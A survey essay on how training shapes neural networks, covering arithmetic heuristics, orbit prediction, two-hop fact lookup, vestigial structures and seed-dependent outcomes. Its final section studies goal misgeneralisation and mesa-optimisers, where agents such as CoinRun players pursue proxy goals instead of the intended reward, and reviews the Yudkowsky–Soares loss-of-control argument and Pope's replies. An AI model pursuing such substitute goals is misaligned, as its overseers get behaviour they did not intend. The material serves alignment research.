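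All of this makes near-optimality plausible, but nobody has measured how much a better adder would impair the rest of the network. The order of learning could also explain the heuristics. In Pythia-6.9B, Nikankin and colleagues found that the heuristics already accounted for most of the model's accuracy at the earliest checkpoint with good arithmetic, and they suggest that models may become stuck with early simple strategies. A method from Quirke and colleagues, who copied their verified addition circuit into a larger network before training that network on subtraction, could help decide between these explanations. Researchers could put an exact adder into a language model, without making the model any larger, and continue training on the original text. If the average loss ended up lower than in an ordinary model trained for equally long, the patchwork of heuristics was not the best solution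 the architecture allowed.

### Longer numbers and newer models

Most of these findings come from models released by 2024 that had to answer in a single step. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on sums of numbers with up to 100 digits, with instructions to write only the answer. Larger models generally did better, but without tools every model became less accurate as the numbers grew.

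Two kinds of mistake accounted for 63% of GPT-5's addition errors and about 90% of the other two models' errors. In the first, the model misaligned the digits of the two numbers. GPT-5 was more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three, probably because its tokens hold three digits each. In the second, the model carried when a column added up to 9 or failed to carry when it added up to 10. Bie and colleagues found that these "close carry" errors occur largely independently of one another.

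Falling accuracy on long numbers doesn't by itself show that a model lacks a general algorithm. About 19% of columns in a random sum add up to 9 or 10, so a 100-digit sum has about 19 of these close carries. A model that applied the school method throughout but got 1% of close carries wrong would solve 96% of 20-digit sums and 83% of 100-digit sums. *The Shape of Addition* proposes a mechanism of this sort, in which noise pushes an internal carry signal over a threshold. Bie and colleagues did not examine the models' internal workings, so their results don't show whether larger models have replaced heuristics with a general method.

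These errors aren't a limit on what AI systems can do. When Gemini 2.5 Pro could run code, it usually computed the sum with a short program. Its few errors came from not using the program or from miscopying the result. Bie and colleagues note that AI systems were already winning medals in mathematics competitions and helping to solve open problems. Today's leading models are newer than any they tested.

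### Orbits without Newton's law

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its only task was to predict the next position, and its predictions on new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999.

The researchers then asked whether it had learned Newton's law of gravitation, by which the force between a planet of mass m₁ and a sun of mass m₂ at distance r is

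F = Gm₁m₂ / r²

where G is a constant. They reasoned that a network which used this law to predict orbits should quickly learn to predict forces. So they trained it further on the true forces at 1% of the positions in our own solar system, but its predictions for the rest were poor. In a larger test, they trained it on the size of the force in thousands of systems. They then used symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law its predictions implied. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, all wrong. One was

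F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁))

which doesn't depend on distance at all. As a comparison, the researchers gave a simple nearest-neighbour method the true masses, positions and velocities. Symbolic regression on its predictions recovered Newton's law every time.

This comparison is less fair than it seems, because the orbits contain almost no information about a planet's mass. Dividing the force by m₁ gives the planet's acceleration, Gm₂/r², which doesn't depend on m₁. The simulations also left out the planets' pull on one another. A network could therefore predict every orbit perfectly and still be unable to work out the force. However, other tests by Vafa and colleagues suggest that the missing information about mass isn't the whole explanation. In the solar system test, they scaled the forces so that each planet's mass cancelled out. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses,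 where both masses affect the motion, and the formula it implied was still wrong (F ∝ m₁/eʳ).

### What predicting orbits requires

Failing to learn Newton's law may have barely hurt the network's performance on its training objective. Kepler's rules, which describe orbits as ellipses, predict positions almost perfectly without any concept of force. A network might also exploit repetition, since a planet like Earth, observed once a week, is almost back where it started after 52 observations. So the mechanism may be close to the true-loss optimum for predicting these orbits but far from the best for physics.

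If Cao and Yamins are right, a harder training task would leave fewer solutions. For example, if the simulated planets noticeably deflected one another, ellipses would no longer be enough to predict their orbits. Researchers could also change the architecture. Vafa and colleagues cite 2023 work in which Lemos and colleagues built Newton's laws of motion into a different kind of network and recovered the law of gravitation from orbital data. This result shows that inductive bias matters, but the network had much less to discover by itself.

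In the board game Othello, Vafa and colleagues found clearer evidence that networks keep what the training objective requires. They trained networks to predict the next move from a list of earlier moves, then trained one of them further to reconstruct the board. Even when it got the board wrong, the legal moves on the reconstructed board often matched those on the real one. Two different boards can allow the same next moves, and treating them alike doesn't make a network's current prediction worse. A transformer still has access to the full list of moves when it makes the next prediction, so it needn't store the whole board. Some of the other networks in the study carry only a fixed amount of information from one move to the next, so treating two boards alike could make their later predictions worse.

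These tests measure how a network learns a new task, not what it contains. The Othello transformer had learned a good deal about the board. After further training, it could tell which colour had more pieces 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for a network that hadn't first learned to predict moves. It failed to treat identical boards identically in other tests, but that doesn't show that it had no representation of the board. Researchers would have to look inside the network to find out whether it had one.

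The researchers also tested three general-purpose models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model the positions in five solar systems, with the size of the force at ten of the 450 positions, and asked it to predict the missing values. Most predictions were poor. The prompt did not say that the numbers were forces, so the test shows that the models failed to recognise a case for Newton's law, but not that they were unable to apply it.

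### A second lookup that comes too late

To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model needs two facts: John Lennon performed "Imagine", and his spouse was Yoko Ono. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied such prompts in six language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They compared cases where a model combined the two facts correctly with cases where it could recall each fact separately but failed to combine them.

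To find out what each layer had computed, they copied its activations into another prompt, designed to make the model describe what they represented. Lennon typically appeared in the early layers, at the word "Imagine", and Ono in later layers, at the end of the question. In Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, the intermediate answer (Lennon in this example) appeared around layer 9 on average when the model answered correctly, and around layer 12 when it didn't.

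This suggests that the first answer sometimes appears only after the layers that store the second fact. For example, if the fact about Lennon's spouse is in layer 10 but Lennon's name appears only in layer 12, the computation has already passed layer 10. Biran and colleagues tested this explanation by saving the activations from a later layer and inserting them at an earlier layer when they ran the same question again, so that the layers in between could process them. This "back-patching" produced the right answer in 32% to 66% of the failed cases, depending on the model and the position in the text.

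These rates count a case as repaired if any pair of layers worked. A model with 32 layers has 496 pairs of a later and an earlier layer, so some repairs could be due to chance. Biran and colleagues don't offer back-patching as a practical method, since nobody yet knows how to choose the right pair in advance. But the repairs show that in many of the failed cases, the network had the information it needed and could use it if it reached the right layer.

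The limit comes from the architecture because a standard transformer runs each layer once per token, in a fixed order. A network that could run the same layers repeatedly would need to store each fact only once. In Amundson's terms, this is a constraint on form. It is not an absolute one, because an ordinary transformer could store the same fact in both early and late layers, but the second copy would take up room for other facts. That copy would lower the average loss only if text often required the second fact without mentioning the first answer, and writers who mention Lennon's spouse usually name Lennon too. The network may therefore be close to optimal for predicting text with these layers, even though it fails at a task that seems simple to researchers.

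How a network learned a fact also seems to affect whether it can combine that fact with others. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) found that models trained on invented facts could not combine two of them without writing out the steps, but could sometimes combine an invented fact with one they already knew. Perhaps facts that appear in many contexts during training are stored in more layers, but the experiment did not test this.

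Even when a model answers a two-step question correctly, it may not rely on the two steps alone. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin alongside a shortcut from Dallas straight to Austin. When they replaced the features for Texas with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento", so the two-step path did influence the answer.

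Newer models are better at combining facts without writing out intermediate steps. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* tested models on questions such as "Which element's atomic number is the age at which Tesla died?" Claude Opus 4 answered 31% of the two-step questions and 7% of the three-step ones correctly, while Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% and 34%. These scores don't show whether Gemini stores facts in more layers, finds the first answer sooner or uses more shortcuts.

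The late lookup limits what a network can do in a single pass, but models that can write out their reasoning avoid the problem. Once a model has written "John Lennon", the name becomes part of its input and passes through every layer, including those that store facts about Lennon. Biran and colleagues expect writing out the reasoning to work far better than back-patching.

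## How the course of training shapes the finished network

Nikankin and colleagues suggested that language models may get stuck with the arithmetic heuristics they learn first. If early strategies can persist, some parts of a finished network may be left over from earlier in training, and a researcher who sees only the finished network might credit them with a use they no longer have. Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models change during training, made this criticism in *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023). The title is her name for interpreting a model from its final state while ignoring how it developed.

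### Working parts, vestiges and side effects

Saphra borrows from biology two reasons why a part of a finished network can misleadingly look important. It may be a vestige, like the human tailbone, which was useful to our ancestors, or it may be a side effect of training that was never useful. Disabling the part doesn't settle whether it is useful. In Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), she gives the example of a neuron whose removal makes a model bad at French. The neuron might help produce French, or it might just interact strongly with many other parts, so that the model breaks down without it.

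She concedes that some functions are obvious even if we don't know how they developed. People knew that eyes see long before they knew about evolution, and a finished model is enough to show that a neuron responds to a certain property. She also accepts that watching a network train can't establish causes by itself. Interpretability researchers have to intervene in training, just as biologists who study antibiotic resistance deliberately expose bacteria to antibiotics. In The Gradient, she proposes only that researchers repeat any analysis of a finished model on several earlier checkpoints. If a structure is responsible for an ability, the two should appear at about the same time.

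In Quanta Magazine, her example of a possible vestige is the class-selective neuron, a neuron in an image classifier that activates strongly for only one class, such as cats. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, added a penalty on selectivity during training. One network's accuracy on new images rose by over 2%. Another network lost no accuracy when its selectivity fell by a factor of 2.5, and lost about 2% when its selectivity fell nearly to zero. These networks could evidently do well with far less selectivity than they normally develop.

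That doesn't yet make the neurons vestiges, because a vestige must once have been useful. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, looked for the earlier use in ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. They measured each neuron's selectivity as

(m − r) / (m + r)

where m is its average activation for its favourite class and r is its average for all the others. A neuron that averages 3 for cats and 1 for everything else scores 0.5. In all but the last block of layers, selectivity shot up during the first pass through the training images and fell back within a few more. A strong penalty on selectivity in those layers from the very start left the network clearly less accurate. The same penalty did little harm if it began after the first pass.

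So the neurons in these layers seem to be vestiges, although Ranadive and colleagues don't know how they help early on. A very strong penalty might also disturb the first steps of learning in ways unrelated to selectivity. In the last block, the neurons stayed selective and the network kept depending on them. Saphra's remark that networks improve without selective neurons therefore holds for one of Leavitt and Morcos's networks, but not in general.

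### Suppressing attention to grammar

*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv, Saphra and colleagues, 2023) tests another suspected side effect in BERT, a language model that learns by guessing hidden words. Some of BERT's attention heads link grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. The paper reports that this pattern appears abruptly during training and that the model's grammar improves soon afterwards. The researchers measured grammar with pairs of sentences such as "The boys saw themselves" and "The boys saw himself". The model is right if it assigns the correct sentence a higher probability, so guessing would score 50%.

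The order of events fits the idea that the attention pattern supports grammar, but doesn't prove it. The researchers therefore changed the objective:

total loss = prediction loss + λ × attention between grammatically linked words

A positive λ suppresses the pattern and a negative λ promotes it. The results are averages over three seeds, and the losses are for prediction:

| Grammatical attention | Loss, 100,000 steps | Grammar, 100,000 steps | Loss, 300,000 steps | Grammar, 300,000 steps |
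|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% | 1.55 | 75% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% | 1.76 | 62% |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 74% | 2.17 | 77% |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% | 1.55 | 76% |

Lasting suppression damaged both prediction and grammar, and the damage to grammar was more than a delay. After 300,000 steps, the suppressed networks predicted words about as well as the ordinary ones had after 100,000, but they scored 62% on grammar, whereas the ordinary ones had scored 74%. The size of that gap is uncertain because there were only three runs of each kind and the lower score had a standard error of five points. Chen and colleagues found signs that the suppressed networks relied more on distant context, so these networks may have reached a similar loss in a different way.

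The experiment supports the view that grammatical attention is useful, which a sceptic about finished networks might not have expected, but it leaves some doubt about what is useful. Saphra points out elsewhere that neighbouring words such as "football match" also predict each other simply because they often occur together. A penalty on attention between grammatically linked words removes those clues too, and the researchers accept that a closely related pattern might be the real cause.

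More of the pattern was not better, however. Promoting it throughout left grammar about the same or slightly better, but made prediction much worse.

At 100,000 steps, the networks with brief early suppression had slightly lower loss than ordinary networks. This comparison is biased in favor of suppression, because the researchers chose to suppress for 3,000 steps after finding that this duration gave the lowest loss at that point. The advantage was gone by 300,000 steps, but the probabilities these networks gave to hidden words still differed more from those of ordinary networks than two ordinary networks' probabilities differed from each other.

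Networks performed worst when the suppression ended at around 6,000 steps, just as they were starting to use the alternative strategy. When the suppression lasted much longer, the sudden rise in grammatical attention never occurred.

### An ability that appears and fades

A network can acquire in-context learning and then lose it as training continues. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to label handwritten characters. Each input contained eight labelled images followed by an unlabelled one, and three of the eight showed the same character as the unlabelled image. Each character always had the same label, so a network could either copy the label from a matching image or memorise the label for each character.

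To test whether the network was copying labels, Singh and colleagues gave the characters new labels, so that only copying would work. Accuracy on this test rose and later declined, while the training loss kept falling. Earlier work with the same set-up had stopped training after 500,000 steps, before accuracy peaked, but Singh and colleagues ran most of their experiments for 50 million steps. Someone who examined a network at 500,000 steps could easily have concluded that copying was its solution to the task.

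A penalty on squared weights preserved the copying throughout training, unless the penalty was too strong. This suggests that copying needs smaller weights than memorising. As in modular addition, the best strategy depends on whether the objective includes the penalty.

The 2023 experiments did not explain why networks learn to copy at all if they later stop doing it. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) examined the internal workings of a smaller transformer with two attention layers, which received two labelled images before the one it had to label. The network ended up with a mixed strategy in which it stores each character's label but gives that label only if it appears somewhere in the input.

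Both strategies use the second layer to find a label in the input and copy it to the output. During the copying phase, the first layer attaches each image to the label that follows it, so the second layer can find the label with a matching image. Later, the first-layer heads attend to each label itself, and the second layer finds the label the network has memorized. When the researchers replaced the second layer in earlier checkpoints with its final version, the networks behaved almost as before, except in checkpoints from the very beginning of training.

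A single layer is enough to learn the final strategy, but the trained two-layer network relies heavily on both of its layers. Removing the first layer's influence on the second layer's attention lowered accuracy from 98.7% to 57.5%, where guessing would give 50%. A researcher who had only the finished network would conclude from this ablation that the task needs both layers.

The evidence suggests that this dependence is not simply a vestige of the copying phase. In networks trained on data where copying was useless, the second layer still went through a period when it could support copying. The researchers showed this by transplanting the layer into new networks, which then learned to copy. Networks seem to come close to copying as they develop the final strategy. Copying also develops more easily on data that allow both strategies than on data that allow only copying.

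Singh and colleagues capture the competition in a simple model, which in outline is

L = (E₁ + μ) × E₂ + interference

E₁ is the error of copying, E₂ is the error of the final strategy, and the last term is a penalty for having both at once. Suppose the network copies perfectly, so E₁ is zero, but E₂ is still 1. If μ is 0.1, the first part of the loss is 0.1, and the network can lower it further by developing the final strategy. If μ is zero, the first part is already zero, so copying persists.

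In the real network, μ stands for whatever makes copying slightly worse. Copying is probably worse because the matching image shows the same character in different handwriting. To test this, the researchers made the two images identical, and copying then persisted in both the small network and 12-layer ones. This is good evidence that the data and objective determine which mechanism these networks end up with.

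They also restarted training from different checkpoints, much as Lenski's group restarted evolution from frozen bacteria. The checkpoints came from a network trained only on data that required the final strategy, and training resumed on data that also allowed copying. Networks restarted from early checkpoints went through a copying phase before reaching the final strategy, while those restarted from later checkpoints reached it without learning to copy.

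### Runs that differ only by seed

Other networks seem to end up in different places. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) repeatedly fine-tuned text classifiers on the same data. They compared pairs of networks by blending their weights in varying proportions, such as 90% of one and 10% of the other, and measuring the loss of each blend. If the loss stays low for every blend, the two networks lie in the same basin of the loss landscape, but if it rises in between, a barrier separates them.

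On each of three tasks, the networks fell into clusters, with low loss between members of the same cluster and barriers of higher loss between clusters. The clusters handled unusual sentences differently. When judging whether one sentence follows from another, one cluster behaved as if it ignored word order, so its networks would have trouble distinguishing "The lawyer thanked the judge" from "The judge thanked the lawyer". Another cluster relied on rules of thumb about syntax.

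Saphra, one of the co-authors, writes in The Gradient that they nearly made the mistake she warns about. One cluster might have contained only slower runs that would join the other cluster with more training, so they examined several checkpoints. Networks near the centre of either cluster became more strongly connected to the rest of it during training, whereas slow runs leaving a cluster would have become less connected to it. Some other networks did move to the better cluster. The seed therefore seems to determine the outcome for some networks, while for others it affects only how long they take to reach the better cluster.

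Much else varies little between seeds. Chen and colleagues also analysed MultiBERTs, a public set of 25 BERT models trained from different seeds, five of which have checkpoints. In all five, grammatical attention rose sharply and levelled off within 20,000 steps, and the grammar scores seem to have risen in the same period. Simon and colleagues cite inductive biases and representations that recur across models as part of their evidence that a general theory of deep learning is possible. They expect such a theory to describe mainly coarse averages, so models could still differ greatly in detail, such as in which channels carry extreme activations.

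In Quanta Magazine, Saphra recommends using the variation between seeds to test whether a structure and an ability are linked. They probably are if they correlate across many runs. The 25 finished MultiBERTs show a limit of this method. The strength of their grammatical attention did not correlate significantly with loss or grammatical ability, although suppressing it harms both. Perhaps every run has more of it than grammar requires, so the remaining differences don't matter. If every run has a structure, then, a missing correlation is only weak evidence that the structure is useless.

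### One picture, two networks

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes the position of a point and outputs the point's colour, so running it on every point produces the whole picture. Each neuron's activity across all the points also forms a picture, so a person can see what the neuron contributes.

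The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 pictures and chose the most interesting, and the software produced mutated offspring, sometimes with extra neurons or connections. Visitors had no fixed target and often changed direction when something unexpected appeared. The researchers rewrote the evolved network in ordinary layers without changing what it computed. They then gave the same architecture random weights and trained it by gradient descent to copy the skull, producing an image that looks identical.

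Inside the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears early, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and the mouth. The trained network builds the two halves of the skull separately and shows the symmetry only in its output.

The difference is easier to see in a weight sweep, where the researchers gradually change one weight and keep the rest fixed. In the evolved network, sweeping one weight raises or lowers the mouth, and sweeping another makes the skull wink. In the trained network, the sweeps mostly break the symmetry and distort the skull with no recognisable pattern.

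From this they propose the fractured entangled representation hypothesis, which concerns networks trained towards a fixed objective. "Fractured" means that a network handles one concept with several disconnected mechanisms, as the trained network does with the two halves of the skull. "Entangled" means that features that should be independent affect one another. In a network trained to copy an image of an apple, for example, changing weights that affected the apple's size also altered its stem. The researchers expect such networks to generalise poorly where data are scarce, and to have trouble building on what they have learned.

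The researchers might have missed a tidy structure if it was spread across many neurons, so they also varied the weights in random combinations and looked at the main directions of variation in each layer. The trained network still looked disordered. Networks with ReLU neurons, a more common design, were disordered too.

Kumar and colleagues call their domain a toy one, and the comparison has other limits. They analyse three of the thousands of pictures that visitors bred: a skull, a butterfly and an apple. They also chose which sweeps to print, though they tried to show both networks at their best and published the full set. These networks are also small and handcrafted, and Simon and colleagues expect their general theory to fail in many such cases.

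A more serious problem is that each network learns only one picture. Kumar and colleagues reply that the picture represents everything the network can do, as all possible answers would for a language model. But when a network is trained on only one skull, drawing each half separately gives the same loss as representing the symmetry. A better test would be to train one network on many skulls, where a shared mechanism would help lower the loss, and the researchers suggest this for future work.

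The weight sweep also favours the evolved network. Picbreeder's visitors chose among mutated pictures, so a network whose mutations produced coherent new pictures was more likely to leave descendants. Visitors may therefore have selected for the property the sweep measures, whereas gradient descent only optimised the network to match the picture.

Earlier work that Kumar and colleagues cite supports this reading. When Woolley and Stanley used the same kind of evolution with Picbreeder images as fixed targets, the resulting networks were much more bloated than the originals. The lack of a fixed target may therefore matter more than the choice between evolution and gradient descent.

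For large models, the evidence is mostly indirect. GPT-3 correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three trials, but answered ten every time for three chickens, two ducks and four geese. GPT-4 gets both right. Kumar and colleagues say that GPT-4 may have unified its methods of adding, or may still have separate methods that now cover more cases. If separate methods can also give correct answers, a model's mistakes count as evidence for the hypothesis, but only examining the mechanism could provide evidence against it. Such examinations have produced mixed findings. Feucht and colleagues, for example, found that Llama 3.1 8B uses one set of neurons to add both ordinary numbers and months.

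### Contingency or delay

A difference between two networks shows contingency only if both had the same data and objective and more training would not remove the difference. The clusters of text classifiers come closest to meeting this standard. Briefly suppressing grammatical attention also led to a lasting difference in outputs, but this is weaker evidence because it came from one deliberate change to the objective and the researchers followed it for only 300,000 steps.

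That brief suppression only made the loss fall faster, and fading in-context learning is a case of slow convergence. The early need for class-selective neurons is largely one too. When Ranadive and colleagues lifted their penalty after the first few passes, the network recovered over more than 20 further passes.

The two skulls don't fit either description, because the networks differed both in their histories and in what the processes that produced them rewarded. To show contingency, someone would have to train the same architecture on the same picture from many seeds and find that only some runs represent the symmetry. More training alone seems unlikely to make the existing copy better organized, since its output already matches the picture and the loss therefore provides almost no gradient to change it.

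Slow convergence still matters when studying real models, because developers stop training long before every change is complete. It is also hard to rule out. The networks that learned to copy labels showed little sign at 500,000 steps that they would later stop copying them, and the researchers found out only by training up to a hundred times longer.

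## Goals that fit the reward only in training

The optimality assumption also underlies the forecast, mentioned in the first section, that a system trained to earn a reward will aim at that reward.

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) distinguish what a system is optimised to do from what, if anything, it optimises for. A designer shapes a bottle cap to keep water in a bottle, but the cap itself has no aim. They call a system an optimiser only if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. Gradient descent is an optimiser in this sense because it searches for weights that give a low loss. A trained network could be one too, for example if it compared several plans before acting. They call such a network a mesa-optimiser, from the Greek for "below".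 Its objective is the mesa-objective, and the training objective is the base objective.

They also define a behavioural objective, the goal an observer would infer from watching everything the system does. A network that follows fixed rules can have a behavioural objective without having a mesa-objective. The experiments below measure behaviour, so they show which goal an agent appears to pursue but not whether it represents that goal internally.

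### Two goals with the same reward

Hubinger and colleagues describe an agent that earns a reward for reaching a door, in mazes where every door happens to be red. An agent that aims for doors and an agent that aims for red things would earn the same reward. They would act differently only in a new maze with, say, a blue door and a red object that isn't a door.

More success in the same kind of maze gives no evidence about which goal the agent has, because both goals predict success in every such maze. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes the general case, in which two settings of a network's weights both do well on the training data but behave differently on new data. Which one training produces depends on inductive bias and on chance, such as the random starting weights.

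### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin, which gives the only reward, worth 10. The researchers trained agents for 200 million time steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, always with the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random reachable place.

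In the tests, the agents generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They still dodged enemies and obstacles, so their skills carried over to the new levels even though the intended goal didn't. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation and distinguish it from a capability failure, in which the agent dies or gets stuck. The behaviour was consistent across several seeds, which suggests that the agents' preference for the end of the level over the coin came more from inductive bias than from the random starting weights.

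An agent running to the right will sometimes touch the coin by accident. The researchers therefore estimated how often an agent would miss a coin it couldn't see. Their trained agents missed the coin somewhat less often, so it may have influenced them slightly. A later study with the same game, *CoinRun* (2023), suggests that a small advantage like this could instead come from trained agents being better at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends.

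Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralisation, and raising that percentage reduced it further. A small difference in reward was enough to cause this change. If an agent that always runs to the end missed half of the randomly placed coins, its average reward at 2% would be 9.9 instead of 10.

### Right, wall or coin

The tests with random coins rule out a strong preference for the coin, but they don't show what the agent pursued instead. It might have been moving right or heading for the wall. In the network Langosco and colleagues trained, one part, the actor, chooses the moves, and another, the critic, estimates how much reward is still to come. They compared the critic's estimates on 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the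 coin made no discernible difference.

They then built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the actor kept moving right and went through it in all 114 cases where it got that far. The actor therefore behaved as if the goal was to move right, and the critic as if the goal was to be at the wall, so a description of the network's goal has to specify which part is meant. The network may have no mesa-objective, since a rule such as "move right and jump over obstacles" would produce the same behaviour without any search.

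Langosco and colleagues also propose a way to decide whether behaviour is goal-directed. They calculate how probable a path would be if it came from an agent pursuing some unknown goal, and how probable it would be if it came from a device with a fixed response to whatever is in front of it. They tested this on paths they had constructed in a grid. The method gave paths that led reliably to the goal's old position a probability of over 99.9% of being goal-directed, and mostly random paths about 7%. The researchers note that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

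A person can directly read the policy of a simple enough agent. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trained an agent whose policy was a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no tests that ends in an action. During training, the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved. The tree showed that the agent had learned a solution for this one layout rather than the general goal. Researchers can't read a large network this way, so for CoinRun they had to design new levels to test each hypothesis.

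### Whether the learned goal earned less

In CoinRun, running to the end of the level earned as much reward in training as aiming for the coin, just as the A-reader and the B-reader tied in the first section's toy case. The agent could therefore have been optimal for its training reward without having the goal its trainers intended.

Under a penalty on complexity, running right might be better than seeking the coin, since the network wouldn't need to recognise coins. Nobody has measured this penalty for the CoinRun agents. Langosco and colleagues suggest that networks tend to learn substitute goals that use simpler features, or features that the network's inductive bias favours. They also expect a substitute to be easier to learn if it gives more frequent feedback than the intended goal. Frequent feedback affects the course of training, so it could favour a substitute even if that substitute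 were slightly worse in the end.

Langosco and colleagues' maze experiments include a less clear case. The researchers trained an agent, a mouse, to find cheese that was always in the top right corner, and it kept going there when they put the cheese elsewhere. They then trained agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner. As the region grew, agents got better at finding cheese anywhere in the maze, but they kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large. An agent that went only to the corner would often have missed the cheese in training, but one that went towards the corner and looked for the cheese once it was close would have lost little or no reward.

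Shah and colleagues describe an agent whose learned preference probably did reduce its reward slightly. It moved around a grid where collecting an apple earned 1 point and colliding with a monster lost 1. It could also pick up shields. If it had a shield, a collision destroyed both the monster and the shield. The best strategy is to collect shields while monsters remain, then collect apples once the monsters are gone. The researchers trained one agent on episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always present, and tested it on episodes of 200 steps.

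By about step 25, trained agents had often destroyed all the monsters, so shields were no longer useful. The agent trained on short episodes still kept collecting them, and finished with more shields and fewer apples than an agent trained on 200-step episodes. An agent trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like the one trained on 200.

The short episodes contained the information needed to learn the intended goal, because the agent sometimes got a reward for collecting apples and never got one for picking up a shield. But a general preference for shields reduced its reward only in the rare moments without monsters. Those moments partly changed its behaviour, since it collected fewer shields than an agent that always preferred them would have. In CoinRun, by contrast, changing 2% of the levels had a large effect. The two experiments differ in too many ways to show how large a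 difference in reward has to be before training reliably favours the better goal.

### The argument from human evolution

People argued about this problem before anyone had demonstrated it in a trained agent, and their main example was humans. Natural selection favours genes that increase inclusive fitness, which is roughly how many copies of its genes an organism passes on, including through relatives it has helped. But people mostly pursue other things, such as food, sex and status. The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides call organisms "adaptation-executers" rather than fitness maximisers. A taste for sugar led our ancestors to ripe fruit, and people still act on it whether or not it helps them reproduce.

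Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares, its president, use this example in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they argue that humans will by default lose control of superhuman AI if anyone builds it. Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, paraphrases their argument about evolution as saying that knowing how selection or training shaped a mind tells us little about what it will want in other circumstances. Someone who knew only that selection favours fitness would have found it very hard to predict that humans would like ice cream, the sweetener sucralose, or sex with contraception. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that developers likewise can't tell from an AI system's training what it will want.

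The argument contains two claims. The first is that an optimising process can produce a mind that doesn't aim at what was optimised. A single example is enough to establish this, and Hubinger and colleagues use evolution as that example. They call it an "evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof, and say that it wouldn't survive intense scrutiny as anything more. The second claim is that the resulting goals are hard to predict. One species is much weaker evidence for this, especially if its goals arose in a way that AI training doesn't share.

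In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Soares accepts that people place some value on fitness but says that they regularly trade it off against other values. Soares argues that if an AI system valued goodness only as much as humans value fitness, the future would not be particularly good.

### Replies to the argument

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, objects that evolution and AI training have different structures. Evolution shapes a person's values only indirectly, through the genome, which sets up a brain that then learns throughout life from its own reward signals and prediction errors. If a brain updates twice a second for 20 years, it makes over a billion updates for each one that evolution makes. The brain's own training objective doesn't include inclusive fitness. Pope considers the gap between fitness and human values an easily predicted result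 of this two-level arrangement, which AI developers have no reason to copy.

Pope also denies that humans were trained in one environment and then used in another. A person born today learns in the modern environment from the start. Ancestral and modern humans are therefore more like two training runs on different data, so it isn't surprising that they want different things. On this account, a child learns to like ice cream because eating it is rewarding.

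Pope's objection works better for ice cream than for sucralose. Newborns already like sweet tastes, so the brain's reward signals respond to sweetness, which went along with nutrition in ancestral conditions but no longer does. The objection also doesn't apply to CoinRun, where gradient descent adjusted the agent's behaviour directly, with no second level, and the agent went from one environment to another without further training. The objection mainly weakens the use of evolution to estimate how often, or how badly, trained goals will go wrong.

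Evolution may also become a better comparison for future AI systems than learning within a human lifetime. In a comment on *Natural selection vs gradient descent*, Charlie Steiner points out that such systems might do a lot of meta-learning, where training produces a system that does much of its learning by itself. Pope thinks this is unlikely to go very far, because current attempts at two-level training don't benefit from using vastly more computation on the inner level.

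Evolution also differs from AI training in what it could select for. A reader's summary of Pope's *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* explains that ancestral humans had no concept of inclusive fitness, so evolution could not have attached a reward to it. A modern AI system does encounter human values in its training data, so it can learn the intended goal, but this isn't guaranteed. The CoinRun agent, for example, saw a coin in every training level and still learned to run to the end.

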